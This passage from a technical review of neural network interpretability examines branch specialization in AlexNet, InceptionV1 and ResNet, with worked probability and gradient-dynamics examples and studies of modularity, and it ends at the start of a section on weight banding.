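ResNet has no labelled branches, but each of its blocks adds something to its input, and the input also travels on unchanged. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write the output of block $i$ as $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. For three blocks, substituting each equation into the next gives

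$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

The output of a residual network is the original input plus one contribution from each block, much as if the blocks were arranged in parallel. Information can pass through each block or around it, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output.

However, truly parallel blocks would all receive the same input, and the output would be $y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0) + f_3(y_0)$. In the real formula, the second block also receives the output of the first. Its contribution cannot be divided exactly into one part for each path, because the blocks contain rectification. For example, suppose $f_2$ is rectification alone, $y_0 = -1$ and $f_1(y_0) = 3$. Applied to the sum of these two values, $f_2$ gives 2. Applied to each separately, it gives 0 and 3, which add up to 3.

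Veit and colleagues removed blocks from trained networks to find out how much the blocks depend on one another. In a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, which has 54 blocks, removing any one block made no noticeable difference, except that removing a downsampling block did modest damage. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose gradually as the researchers removed more blocks or swapped pairs of them, and it was still around 20% with ten blocks removed.

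These results partly support treating residual blocks as branches, since a block that depended heavily on its predecessor would fail without it. But a residual block does not meet the strict definition of a branch. The order of the blocks matters, because shuffling them raises the error. Veit and colleagues also found that most of the training signal reaching the first layer of the 110-layer network comes through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, which are short for this network but still run through several blocks in succession.

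Robustness to removal isn't evidence of specialization either, because a block that can be removed without changing average accuracy may be redundant, or may serve only a few categories that hardly affect the average. Voss and colleagues report that residual blocks typically specialize in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, and suggest that a block's exact depth matters less in these networks. They give no counts for them, so this evidence is much weaker than their evidence from InceptionV1.

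### AlexNet's colour and black-and-white filters

The earliest known example is in AlexNet, whose designers split each layer's neurons evenly between two graphics processors (GPUs). Neurons in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from the previous layer's maps on the same GPU, while those in the third layer take input from both GPUs. The first two layers therefore form one pair of branches, and the third to fifth form another.

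AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, 48 on each GPU. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the kernels on GPU 1 as largely indifferent to colour and those on GPU 2 as largely specific to it. They reported that this division appeared in every training run, whatever the initial weights, although which GPU took which role could change. Voss and colleagues describe the first group as black-and-white Gabor filters and the second as detectors of colour at low spatial frequency, which respond to broad patches instead of fine stripes. They found the same division after retraining AlexNet, in other architectures with the first few layers split in two, and in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet.

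A later study with more measurements found the division less regular. Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 versions of AlexNet in which all five convolutional layers run in two separate streams. Tamura measured how selective each first-layer filter is for colour by correlating its red, green and blue weights. If $r_{\min}$ is the lowest of the three correlations, then

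$$\text{colour index} = \frac{1 - r_{\min}}{2}$$

A black-and-white filter has the same pattern in all three channels, so its lowest correlation is 1 and its index is 0. If one channel's pattern is the exact reverse of another's, the index is 1.

In one network, the median index was 0.46 in one stream and 0.005 in the other. In another, the medians were 0.007 and 0.019, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two streams differed significantly in colour selectivity in 12 of the 16 networks, in orientation selectivity in 10 and in preferred spatial frequency in 10. They differed in all three respects in eight networks, and in each of these the colour-selective stream preferred lower frequencies and was less selective for orientation.

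The division is common, but not universal. This finding doesn't directly refute the 2012 report, since Tamura's streams stay separate for longer than AlexNet's and the training settings varied. For example, networks trained on smaller batches of images tended to divide more clearly, though results varied even at the same batch size. Tamura also found the division in one two-stream VGG11 and one two-stream ResNet26. In an AlexNet with three streams, one specialized in colour, while the other two had black-and-white filters of medium and high frequency.

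The later layers of the original AlexNet are harder to interpret than the first. First-layer weights apply directly to red, green and blue, so researchers can display them as small colour pictures, but later layers require feature visualization. Using it, Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters of neurons, each on one GPU, instead of one overall division. They couldn't be confident that these clusters were more than noise, because some would appear by chance. With two equal branches, five related neurons would all fall on the same side about once in 16 times, so about three in 48 such groups would do so.

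Tamura's networks show a clearer division in later layers. The images that most excited the neurons differed in colourfulness between the streams in 15 of the 16 networks for the second and third layers, and in all 16 for the fourth and fifth. Networks with a larger difference in the first layer tended to have a larger difference in later layers, which suggests that the later difference comes partly from the first layer. In AlexNet, the third layer mixes the two groups, so less of the division can carry over to the later branches.

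### Counting features in InceptionV1

A small branch provides clearer evidence than half of a layer, because few features should be in it by chance. The 5×5 branch is the smallest, or ties for the smallest, in every block of InceptionV1 except mixed3b, where only the pooling branch is smaller. Voss and colleagues counted two types of feature in the early blocks. The last column of the table gives the chance that all features of a type would be in the 5×5 branch if placed at random.

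| Block | Type of feature | Neurons in the 5×5 branch | Expected there | Found there | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Black-and-white versus colour | 32 of 256 | 1.1 | 9 of 9 | 2.5 in 10⁹ |
| mixed3b | Curve-related | 96 of 480 | 6 | 30 of 30 | 1.7 in 10²³ |

The probabilities follow from the formula above:

$$\frac{\binom{32}{9}}{\binom{256}{9}} \approx 2.5\times10^{-9}, \qquad \frac{\binom{96}{30}}{\binom{480}{30}} \approx 1.7\times10^{-23}$$

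Voss and colleagues give these probabilities only as upper limits, 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰. The probability depends heavily on the size of the branch. If all nine colour detectors had been in the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, which has half of the layer's neurons, it would have been about 1 in 600.

All 30 curve-related features, which include curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes, are in the 5×5 branch, but they make up less than a third of its 96 neurons. The branch also has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with the curves. The nine colour detectors likewise make up just over a quarter of their branch. A branch can therefore contain all the features of one type and still consist mostly of other features.

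Voss and colleagues think that the 5×5 branch of mixed4a specializes in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. They had not sorted all the neurons in that block, so they couldn't calculate a probability for it.

### What the probabilities establish

The calculation assumes that someone chose the categories without knowing which branch each neuron belongs to. But the researchers discovered branch specialization while browsing the neurons of InceptionV1, and they chose the two examples because they are striking. Choosing the best of many possible examples makes a coincidence more likely. Even if they could have picked from 10,000 combinations of feature type and branch, however, the chance of finding at least one as extreme as the colour example would be at most about 1 in 40,000, and far smaller for the curves.

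The result also depends on how people sorted neurons into categories, which they did by eye. Suppose the researchers had overlooked three black-and-white versus colour detectors in other branches of mixed3a. The specialized branch would then have 9 of the 12, and the chance of it having at least that many under random placement would be about 4 in 10 million. A few doubtful neurons would therefore not remove the effect, though a badly biased sorting could.

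Related features are also not independent draws, which is a harder problem. InceptionV1's curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, and circles and spirals are built from curves. If the 30 features always moved in five groups, the chance that all five groups fell in the 5×5 branch would be about 1 in 3,000. If they always moved as one group, it would be 1 in 5. But if related features always end up in the same branch, that is itself branch specialization. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against random placement in this network, but it doesn't show how often a new training run would put the curves in the same branch. Voss and colleagues have the impression that curve branches are common, but mixed3b's is the only one they examined carefully.

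The branches of InceptionV1 also differ in kernel size, so the clustering might have little to do with the branches being separate. A feature that spans a wide area may simply need a larger kernel. Szegedy and colleagues designed the blocks with a similar expectation, that 1×1 convolutions would cover groups of correlated neurons concentrated at one position and larger kernels would cover more spread-out groups.

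For curves, the baseline of equal likelihood is too generous, because a 1×1 kernel can't assemble a long curve from short pieces at different positions. If only the 3×3 and 5×5 branches of mixed3b could contain the 30 features, 288 neurons remain, and the chance becomes about 1.4 in 10¹⁶. So the limits of 1×1 kernels can't explain the result, but a bias toward 5×5 kernels over 3×3 ones still could.

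Voss and colleagues reply by comparing mixed3a with mixed3b. The two blocks are adjacent, have fairly similar features and work on the same 28×28 grid. If kernel size alone determined the division, both 5×5 branches should specialize in the same things. Yet they see no curves in mixed3a's 5×5 branch and no colour in mixed3b's.

This is a good argument against kernel size as the only cause. It doesn't rule out kernel size as one of several causes, because the two blocks also differ in their inputs and in the width of their branches. The 5×5 convolution in mixed3a receives 16 channels from the thinning step before it, compared with 32 in mixed3b. Retraining InceptionV1 with the same kernel size in every branch would be a better test. AlexNet provides a simpler version of that test, since its two groups of first-layer filters have the same kernel size and still divide by colour.

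### Features that belong to more than one neuron

The counts treat each neuron as one feature, but a sparse autoencoder can find features spread across several neurons, possibly in different branches. In an appendix to the paper on missing curve detectors, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all four branches of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature lies in the 5×5 branch.

The most localized features were about 80% in the 5×5 branch, and others were almost entirely outside it. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the most localized, which agrees with the neuron counts. But no feature lay entirely in the branch, and Gorton thinks many are probably spread across branches, so the division looks less absolute than it did from the count of "30 out of 30". Gorton also left out negative weights, so the percentages don't include neurons whose activity a feature lowers.

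In preliminary results for later blocks, mixed4e resembled mixed3b, but in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Gorton did not examine what these concentrated features detect.

Bozoukov studied mixed4a to mixed4e with a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* strongest features active instead of penalising activity. He used *k* = 32 and a dictionary with 16 times as many features as the layer had neurons. In mixed4a, the features in the 5×5 branch fit the earlier guess that it detects complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, many respond to animals in a particular pose or place, such as facing left. Mixed4c has both pose features and general animal features. The features in mixed4d and mixed4e are more specific to particular species, especially dogs. Colour features in mixed4d lie largely in the 1×1 branch.

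For one animal feature in mixed4c, Bozoukov reports that neurons in the 5×5 branch account for around 40% of its total norm, and concludes that it is specialized in that branch. The norm is the length of the feature's direction, but the paper doesn't specify how it calculates the share, and this affects the conclusion. Take a feature spread evenly over all $N$ neurons of a layer, $n$ of them in the branch. Its share of the squared length is $n/N$, but the ratio of the two lengths is $\sqrt{n/N}$:

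| Block | Neurons in the 5×5 branch | Even share of squared length | Even ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 20% | 45% |
| mixed4a | 48 of 512 | 9% | 31% |
| mixed4b and mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 12% | 35% |
| mixed4e | 128 of 832 | 15% | 39% |

If the 40% is a share of squared length, it is more than three times what an evenly spread feature would have. If it is a ratio of lengths, it is barely above the 35% expected without specialization. The same uncertainty applies to the animal-part features of mixed4d, which Bozoukov places mostly between 40% and 60%. Gorton's 80% for mixed3b is well above the baseline in either case.

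Bozoukov gives examples rather than a complete list of features by branch. This matters particularly for animal features, which should be common throughout these blocks because 398 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are animate by Tamura's count. Finding many animal features in one branch is little evidence of specialization without knowing how common they are in the others. The examples are useful evidence about which features exist and where some of them are, but they don't establish how strongly the middle blocks specialize.

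Bozoukov also traces a sequence of features from mixed4b to mixed4d. Features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces, which in turn feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs. At each step, the 5×5 branch contributes most. The architecture doesn't make such a sequence more likely, since every branch of a block receives the outputs of all four branches of the previous block. If similar features do recur in branches of the same kernel size, kernel size probably does play some part in how features are divided among branches, but a single example can't settle this.

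### Clustering and separate function

Even when features cluster clearly, the branches may not do separate jobs. Two branches could contain different kinds of filters and still give later layers much the same information. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, therefore measure function directly, in three ways:

- they train a small network to read a particular piece of information from one module, which shows what information the module contains;
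- they silence a module and measure which abilities suffer;
- they hold one part of the input fixed, vary the rest and correlate the module's responses.

They applied these measures to small recurrent networks made of two modules, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but ideally the modules needed to exchange only whether each digit was odd or even. Even so, the modules specialized only weakly until the researchers removed nearly all the connections between them. Specialization was weaker still when both modules received the same input, as the branches of an Inception block do. Results from such small networks can't be used to predict how InceptionV1 behaves, but they show that separating modules doesn't guarantee that they will perform separate functions.

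Tamura's networks provide evidence closer to AlexNet. Tamura measured how much each stream's activations differed between every pair of 1,000 images, then correlated these differences across the two streams. In the first layer, the median correlation was 0.82, and it was just as high in networks whose streams differed strongly in colour selectivity. So the colour and black-and-white filters distinguish images in much the same way at that stage. By the fifth layer, the median had fallen to 0.33, and the streams represented images quite differently.

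Tamura then silenced one stream at a time. In one network, the correct category was among the five best guesses for 52% of images. This fell to 22% without the first stream and to 29% without the second. Tamura also calculated the probability that a randomly chosen animate category lost more accuracy than a randomly chosen inanimate one. A value of 0.5 means that neither group lost more accuracy than the other. The value was 0.54 for the first stream, which is not significantly above 0.5, and 0.67 for the second.

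The two streams differed significantly on this measure in 13 of the 16 networks, and streams with more colour-selective filters tended to matter more for animals. This is good evidence that the streams have different functions, though these overlap considerably. Wherever the loss differed significantly between animals and inanimate objects, it was greater for animals, so no stream specialized in inanimate objects. The strength of the colour division was unrelated to the network's accuracy.

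Brokman and Gilboa can observe each branch's function more directly, because each of their branches produces its own score for every category. They trained a network of 16 small ResNet-like branches on CIFAR-10. Some branches contributed mainly to certain categories, and others contributed almost nothing. Two branches differed within categories: one gave its highest scores to close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and the other to whole bodies. The researchers found this difference by looking at the highest-scoring images, so it is less certain than the difference between categories.

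A study of language models illustrates how structure can be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a copying task with either rare or common words. An algorithm removed connections that made little difference to the output, leaving a circuit for each word frequency. The circuits for rare and common words differed, as if the models had a separate mechanism for each.

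Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared for only one frequency range and added them to the connections common to all ranges. Specialized connections should have helped mainly with words from their own range, but these helped with words from the other ranges 81% to 97% as much. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". The same methods did detect a difference in small models trained to use two different rules, so they can find real specialization. They would have missed very small effects, though, and the study did not examine specialization among the features inside a component.

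The result doesn't imply that InceptionV1's specialization is illusory. Many of the differences between the language-model circuits came from the search algorithm, which can keep different connections each time it runs, whereas the positions of the curve detectors are fixed in the trained network. But function still needs to be tested separately from location. One could silence the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, measure which later features and categories are impaired, and compare the result with silencing 96 neurons from the other branches. Voss and colleagues report no such experiment, so their counts establish where the curve features are, but not whether the branch works as a separate unit.

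## Why branches specialize, and whether the division exists without them

*Branch Specialization* offers two explanations for the clustering in AlexNet and InceptionV1. One is that a feedback loop during training draws related features into the same branch. The other is that ordinary networks already contain the division and branches only make it visible. Both could be true, but testing them requires different evidence.

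### A feedback loop within a branch

In a two-layer branch, training favours first-layer features that the second layer can use, and second-layer features that can be built from those in the first. If the first layer happens to contain a few detectors for short curves, detectors for longer curves are easier to build in that branch than elsewhere. Once the long-curve detectors form, they increase the training signal that improves the short-curve detectors. Voss and colleagues present this loop as an intuition and report no experiment that isolates it.

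A toy case shows how such a loop can enlarge a small difference. Two branches, A and B, have $D$ layers each, with one weight per layer and no rectification. All the weights in A have the value $a$ and all those in B have the value $b$. The input is 1, the network adds the two outputs, and the target is also 1. If training takes very small steps to reduce the squared error, the weights change at the rates

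$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{D-1}\,(1 - a^D - b^D), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b^{D-1}\,(1 - a^D - b^D)$$

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both branches. The factor $a^{D-1}$ is the product of the other weights in branch A, so each layer learns faster when the other weights in its branch are larger. Suppose $a$ starts at 0.11 and $b$ at 0.10. The table gives each branch's share of the output when the error reaches zero.

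| Layers per branch | Quantity that stays constant | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a - b$ | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | $a / b$ | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 3 | $1/b - 1/a$ | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| 4 | $1/b^2 - 1/a^2$ | 99.7% | 0.3% |

With two layers, A's weights stay 10% larger than B's throughout. With three layers, A's weights start 10% larger and grow 21% faster than B's, so the gap widens until A supplies most of the output.

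In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022), Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice derived this behaviour for wide linear networks with full weight matrices. They split the task into independent features and found that, as depth increases, each feature tends to concentrate in one pathway. The pathways of an infinitely wide network would start out equal and share every feature, but in a finite network the random initial weights make them unequal. Simulations of networks with nonlinear layers gave the same main result. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes the process as a race, in which a pathway specializes if it finishes learning before the other begins.

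These results explain why a single feature might form in only one branch, but not why thirty curve-related features would all form in the same one. In the linear theory the features are independent, so where one curve forms has no effect on where the next one does. Two equal branches would each get about half of them. Clustering by type requires related features to share components, as circles and spirals share short curves. The feedback hypothesis includes this sharing, but the mathematics supporting it does not.

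### Large training steps can restore the balance

The toy case also assumes very small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger steps can undo the concentration. If $H$ branches of $L$ layers contribute the amounts $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_H$ to a feature, the steepest curvature of the error around that solution is

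$$\lambda = L \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_h^{\,2 - 2/L}$$

Training with step size $\eta$ cannot settle where the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In the toy case with three layers, $\lambda$ is 3 if one branch supplies the whole output and 2.38 if each supplies half. A step size of 0.75 allows a curvature of up to 2.67, so training can settle on the equal split but not on the solution where one branch supplies everything.

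In Kim and Lee's simulations, one branch first became dominant, as it does with small steps. The error then oscillated, and part of the feature moved to the other branch until the curvature fell to the limit. The same two phases appeared in a small nonlinear network with two branches. The feedback loop may therefore be weaker in practice than the small-step theory predicts. But it is unknown whether ImageNet training reaches this oscillating phase, and AlexNet's division persisted through ordinary training.

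### The gradient of summed branches

Brokman and Gilboa analysed networks that add up the outputs $v_k$ of identical branches. For a weight $w_k$ in branch $k$, the gradient of the loss $L$ has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{dL}{df}$$

The term $dL/df$ depends on the error of the whole network $f$, so it is the same for every branch. The other term depends only on how the branch's own output changes with the weight. Once the network gets an example right, the shared term is zero and no branch changes in response to that example, even if the correct output came entirely from one branch.

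The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which shows how a change in one weight alters the gradient of another. For a squared error and a single output, the entry for weights in two different branches is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_k\,\partial w_l} = \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w_k}\cdot\frac{\partial v_l}{\partial w_l}$$

This is zero for any example if either branch is insensitive to it. Take $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ and $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-w_2 x)$, with positive weights. Only the first branch responds to $x = 1$ and only the second to $x = -1$, so the product is zero for both inputs. The Hessian is then block-diagonal, with one block per branch. A small change to one branch doesn't change the other's gradient, so each can keep learning independently.

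Brokman and Gilboa computed the Hessian for the first-layer weights of a 16-branch image classifier and found it almost block-diagonal. They conjecture that training leads to this structure, but their argument for this is less secure than the measurement. They assume that training stops only when the gradient is zero for every example, whereas ordinary training can stop when the gradients average to zero. The block structure helps explain why a division is stable once formed, but not how it starts.

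### Specialized and silent branches

In Brokman and Gilboa's simplest experiments, each branch was a single neuron with one weight, one constant and leaky rectification, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. One task was to turn the inputs −1, 0, 0 and 1 into 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For each number of branches from 2 to 30, they trained the network from 1,000 random starts. The success rate rose with the number of branches and reached about 100% at ten. In a typical two-branch run, one branch responded to each input while the other was nearly inactive. Less often, both responded to the same input.

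A second task had the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the targets 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Adding more branches hardly changed the number of active ones. In one run with 20 branches, only three were active, meaning their response was at least a tenth of the largest.

The 16-branch CIFAR-10 classifier, with about 80,000 parameters in each branch, showed the same mixture of specialized and silent branches. The researchers also trained nine-branch image generators, in which separate branches produced features such as fur texture, whiskers and the lighting of a face.

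The outputs of different branches were only weakly correlated, but low correlation alone is poor evidence of specialization, because a silent branch is uncorrelated with everything. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports a similar problem in recurrent networks trained with a penalty on information shared between two groups of neurons. In 10 of 20 runs, the weights developed no clear modular structure. In the failed run that the paper examines in detail, one group handled nearly all of the task and the other produced mostly noise.

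### From summed branches to Inception blocks

InceptionV1 stacks the outputs of its branches instead of adding them. This matters less than it seems, because the next layer has separate weights for each branch's channels. For two branches,

$$W\begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{pmatrix} = W_1 v_1 + W_2 v_2$$

Stacking the branches and then applying a layer of weights is therefore the same as passing each branch through one more layer of its own and adding the results. A 5×5 branch then has three layers: the 1×1 thinning step, the 5×5 convolution and its share of the next block's weights. In the toy case, three layers were enough for an imbalance to grow. However, the toy case has no rectification. In a real network, the sum also feeds many later layers that are themselves changing, so the shared error term is much more complicated.

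InceptionV1's unequal branches are a bigger difference. Its branches differ greatly in kernel size and width from the start, whereas in Brokman and Gilboa's networks, as in AlexNet, only the initial weights can determine which role each branch acquires. Retraining InceptionV1 several times would test whether these built-in differences or random imbalances determine where features form. If the built-in differences do, the same features should appear in the same branch in each run; otherwise, they should sometimes switch branches.

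Bozoukov asks whether the feedback loop could also connect the 5×5 branches of successive blocks, which have similar animal features. The original hypothesis doesn't predict this, because the branches are separate only within a block.

### A division in the weights of unbranched layers

The features that form in branched networks also form in networks without branches. Voss and colleagues therefore suspected that ordinary networks contain loosely connected groups of neurons, and that each group ends up in one branch when branches are available. To test this, they examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which are not branched. They took the absolute values of the weights, so that inhibitory and excitatory connections of the same strength counted equally. They then applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns,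 ordered from largest to smallest.

Suppose that each layer has two black-and-white neurons followed by two colour neurons, and that neurons of the same kind have stronger connections. With a column for each neuron in the first layer and a row for each in the second, the decomposition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3&3&1&1\\ 3&3&1&1\\ 1&1&3&3\\ 1&1&3&3 \end{pmatrix} = 8\,u_1u_1^{\top} + 4\,u_2u_2^{\top}$$

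$$u_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$$

The first pattern contributes 2, the average connection strength, to every entry. The second adds 1 to connections within a group and subtracts 1 from connections between groups. The signs in $u_2$ show which neurons belong to the same group, even if the neurons were in a random order.

In InceptionV1, the largest factor separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to be spatial frequency. The result was the same whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places365.

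In the example, however, the division appears in the second factor and not the first. This is typical of matrices without negative entries, whose largest factor mainly reflects how strong each neuron's connections are overall. If the average of 2 is subtracted beforehand, the division becomes the first factor. The article's credits describe the experiment as principal component analysis, which normally includes such a subtraction, but its main text doesn't mention one. Without it, a difference in strength could look like a division. Take one black-and-white and one colour neuron in each layer:

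$$\begin{pmatrix} 4&2\\ 2&1 \end{pmatrix} = 5\,uu^{\top}, \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1)$$

The only factor gives the black-and-white neuron 0.89 and the colour neuron 0.45, so it separates them clearly. But both neurons in the second layer receive twice as much from the black-and-white neuron as from the colour one, so there are no separate groups.

### The four-branch prediction

If frequency is the second factor, a first layer with more than two branches should divide by frequency as well as colour. Voss and colleagues trained a small ImageNet network with four branches in its first layer and roughly the design of InceptionV1 after that. The four branches contained:

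- high-frequency black-and-white filters;
- medium-frequency filters, mostly black-and-white;
- medium-frequency colour filters;
- low-frequency colour filters.

The prediction was correct, and the streams of Tamura's three-stream AlexNet also differed in both colour and frequency. But none of the four branches combined colour with high frequency or black-and-white with low frequency, so they look more like steps along one scale than combinations of two separate divisions. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a feedback loop would cluster similar filters even if unbranched networks had no such groups.

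Two early layers are limited evidence for a general claim about neural networks. First-layer neurons receive the red, green and blue values directly, which makes colour an unusually clear distinction. The most striking cluster in InceptionV1, the curve features in mixed3b, is several layers later, and the article reports no decomposition at that depth. A similar analysis of an unbranched network could show whether its curve detectors and their components also form a loosely connected group.

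### Modules across whole networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups throughout a network, without regard to what the neurons detect. They connected the channels of successive layers by the size of their weights and used an algorithm to divide them into 12 clusters $X_1, \ldots, X_{12}$. The quality of a division is its normalised cut:

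$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total weight between a cluster and the rest of the network, and the denominator is the total weight of all connections of the cluster's neurons, so lower values mean clearer clusters. In the example with eight neurons, the weights between the two groups add up to 8, and each group has a volume of 32, so the cut is 8/32 + 8/32 = 0.5. If every weight were 2, the cut would be 1.

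Filan and colleagues also computed the cut after randomly shuffling each layer's weights, a control the singular value experiment lacks. They tested versions of VGG, ResNet and Inception trained on ImageNet, and all were more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. This is the best evidence that unbranched networks have some modular structure, because VGG has no branches. Inception-V3 was quite clustered in absolute terms, which the researchers attribute to its branched design.

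Smaller networks gave mixed results. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clustered than their shuffled copies, unless training included both dropout and pruning (the removal of weak weights). *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found that five of ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all 320 shuffled copies, and described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

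Clusters of strongly connected units need not correspond to types of feature or to separate functions. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs from the functional modularity that engineers design. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering neurons because two functions can share a neuron but use different weights. They instead freeze a trained network and learn which weights can be removed without harming performance on a chosen task.

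They applied this method to two unbranched image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each category, they kept only the weights that the other nine needed. Accuracy dropped sharply on the omitted category but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Unbranched networks therefore divide some of their work between different weights. But the division is by category, and the experiment doesn't show whether those weights form connected groups that a branch could capture.

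Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues counts against the idea that similar functions naturally group together. They trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The network learned addition twice, since accuracy on one sum remained at 92% to 94% when they removed all the weights needed for the other. How much two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation.

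### Limited connections and competition

Voss and colleagues also argue that if parts of a network can exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features together, because they probably need to share more information with each other. In Béna and Goodman's pairs of recurrent modules, moderately limited connections were not enough on their own to produce specialization, but specialization was stronger when the modules were small. When both modules received the same two digits, specialization depended mostly on whether one module had enough neurons to recognise both. This fits the observation that InceptionV1's smallest branches specialize most clearly, although clustering is also easier to notice in a small branch.

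Competition has a stronger effect. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a fully connected layer into four modules and, for each image, silenced all but the most active one. They note that this process reinforces itself, since a slightly more responsive module receives more examples and so becomes more dominant. To keep one module from taking every image, they added a training objective that rewards a clear choice for each image and equal use of the modules overall. The feedback hypothesis has the same difficulty, because a loop that strengthens the leading branch explains a division only if something stops that branch from acquiring every feature. In InceptionV1, the limited size of each branch may prevent this.

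The researchers measured how much the most active module reveals about an image's category, on a scale from 0 to about 1.39. They compared their method with ordinary training and with training that concentrates the weights within predefined groups, using 100 ImageNet categories:

| Training | Accuracy | Information about the category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 |
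| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Clustering the weights produced almost no specialization by category, which supports the warning about graph-based modules. Silencing a module gave less clear results. With competing modules, the categories that relied most on the silenced module lost 11.0 percentage points more accuracy than the others. In the ordinary network the difference was 10.6 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on competition. In the following layer, the gap was much larger with competing modules than in the ordinary network.

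### Comparison with the brain

Area V2 of the primate visual cortex has two kinds of stripe, one sensitive to orientation or brightness and the other containing colour-selective neurons. Voss and colleagues note the resemblance to AlexNet's two groups of filters but, as non-specialists, are unsure how useful the comparison is. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes consider it striking that specialization appears without design rules for each branch. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. If artificial networks are a guide, the mechanisms that separate the pathways may be the critical ones.

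Mammals have a ventral visual pathway that supports object recognition and a dorsal one that supports motion perception. *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with recordings from mice. The researchers trained a ResNet with two identical pathways to predict how short videos continue. One pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and was better at recognising objects, while the other came to resemble the dorsal areas and was better at judging the direction of moving dots. A network with a single pathway matched mainly the ventral areas.

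When Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same two-pathway network to name the actions in the videos, both pathways became ventral-like. Separate pathways were therefore not enough to produce this division; the training objective also mattered. AlexNet's colour division, by contrast, appeared in a network trained only to name categories, so different divisions may have different requirements.

The role each pathway took varied with the random initial weights. A later conference abstract, *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks* (Bakhtiari, 2022), reports that slight statistical differences between the pathways' initial weights mainly determined their roles. Giving one pathway the extra task of estimating the viewer's own motion did not fully control which role it took, but training it on that task beforehand did. This is direct evidence that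 an early imbalance can decide how two branches divide their work.

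## Weight banding and the experiments on its cause

Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer. The layer's neurons share this pattern, whereas branch specialization divides a layer's neurons into groups. No single weight is unusual. Ludwig Schubert, a co-author of *Weight Banding*, discovered the pattern by accident and thought it was a bug.

A neuron in a late layer has one kernel for each input channel. Let $w_c(y,x)$ be the weight from input channel $c$ at row $y$ and column $x$ of the kernel. In a perfectly banded neuron,

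$$w_c(y,x) = r_c(y)$$

The right side depends on the row but not on the column, and the pattern across rows can differ between channels. For example, a neuron might have positive weights from a sky detector along the whole top row and from a grass detector along the whole bottom row. It would respond to sky above grass, and moving either one sideways within the kernel would not change its response. The kernel slides over the whole map, so its rows encode only whether something is above or below the neuron's position, not how high it is in the photograph.

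Real bands are less regular. Some neurons have extra weight at the centre of the middle band.

### Showing the weights as three colours

A late neuron has too many incoming weights to display directly. Mixed5b receives 832 channels, so if we multiply in the thinning step, a single neuron in its 5×5 branch has 25 × 832 = 20,800 weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, recommend reducing the channels to three factors by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF):

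$$w_c(y,x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k(y,x)\,h_k(c)$$

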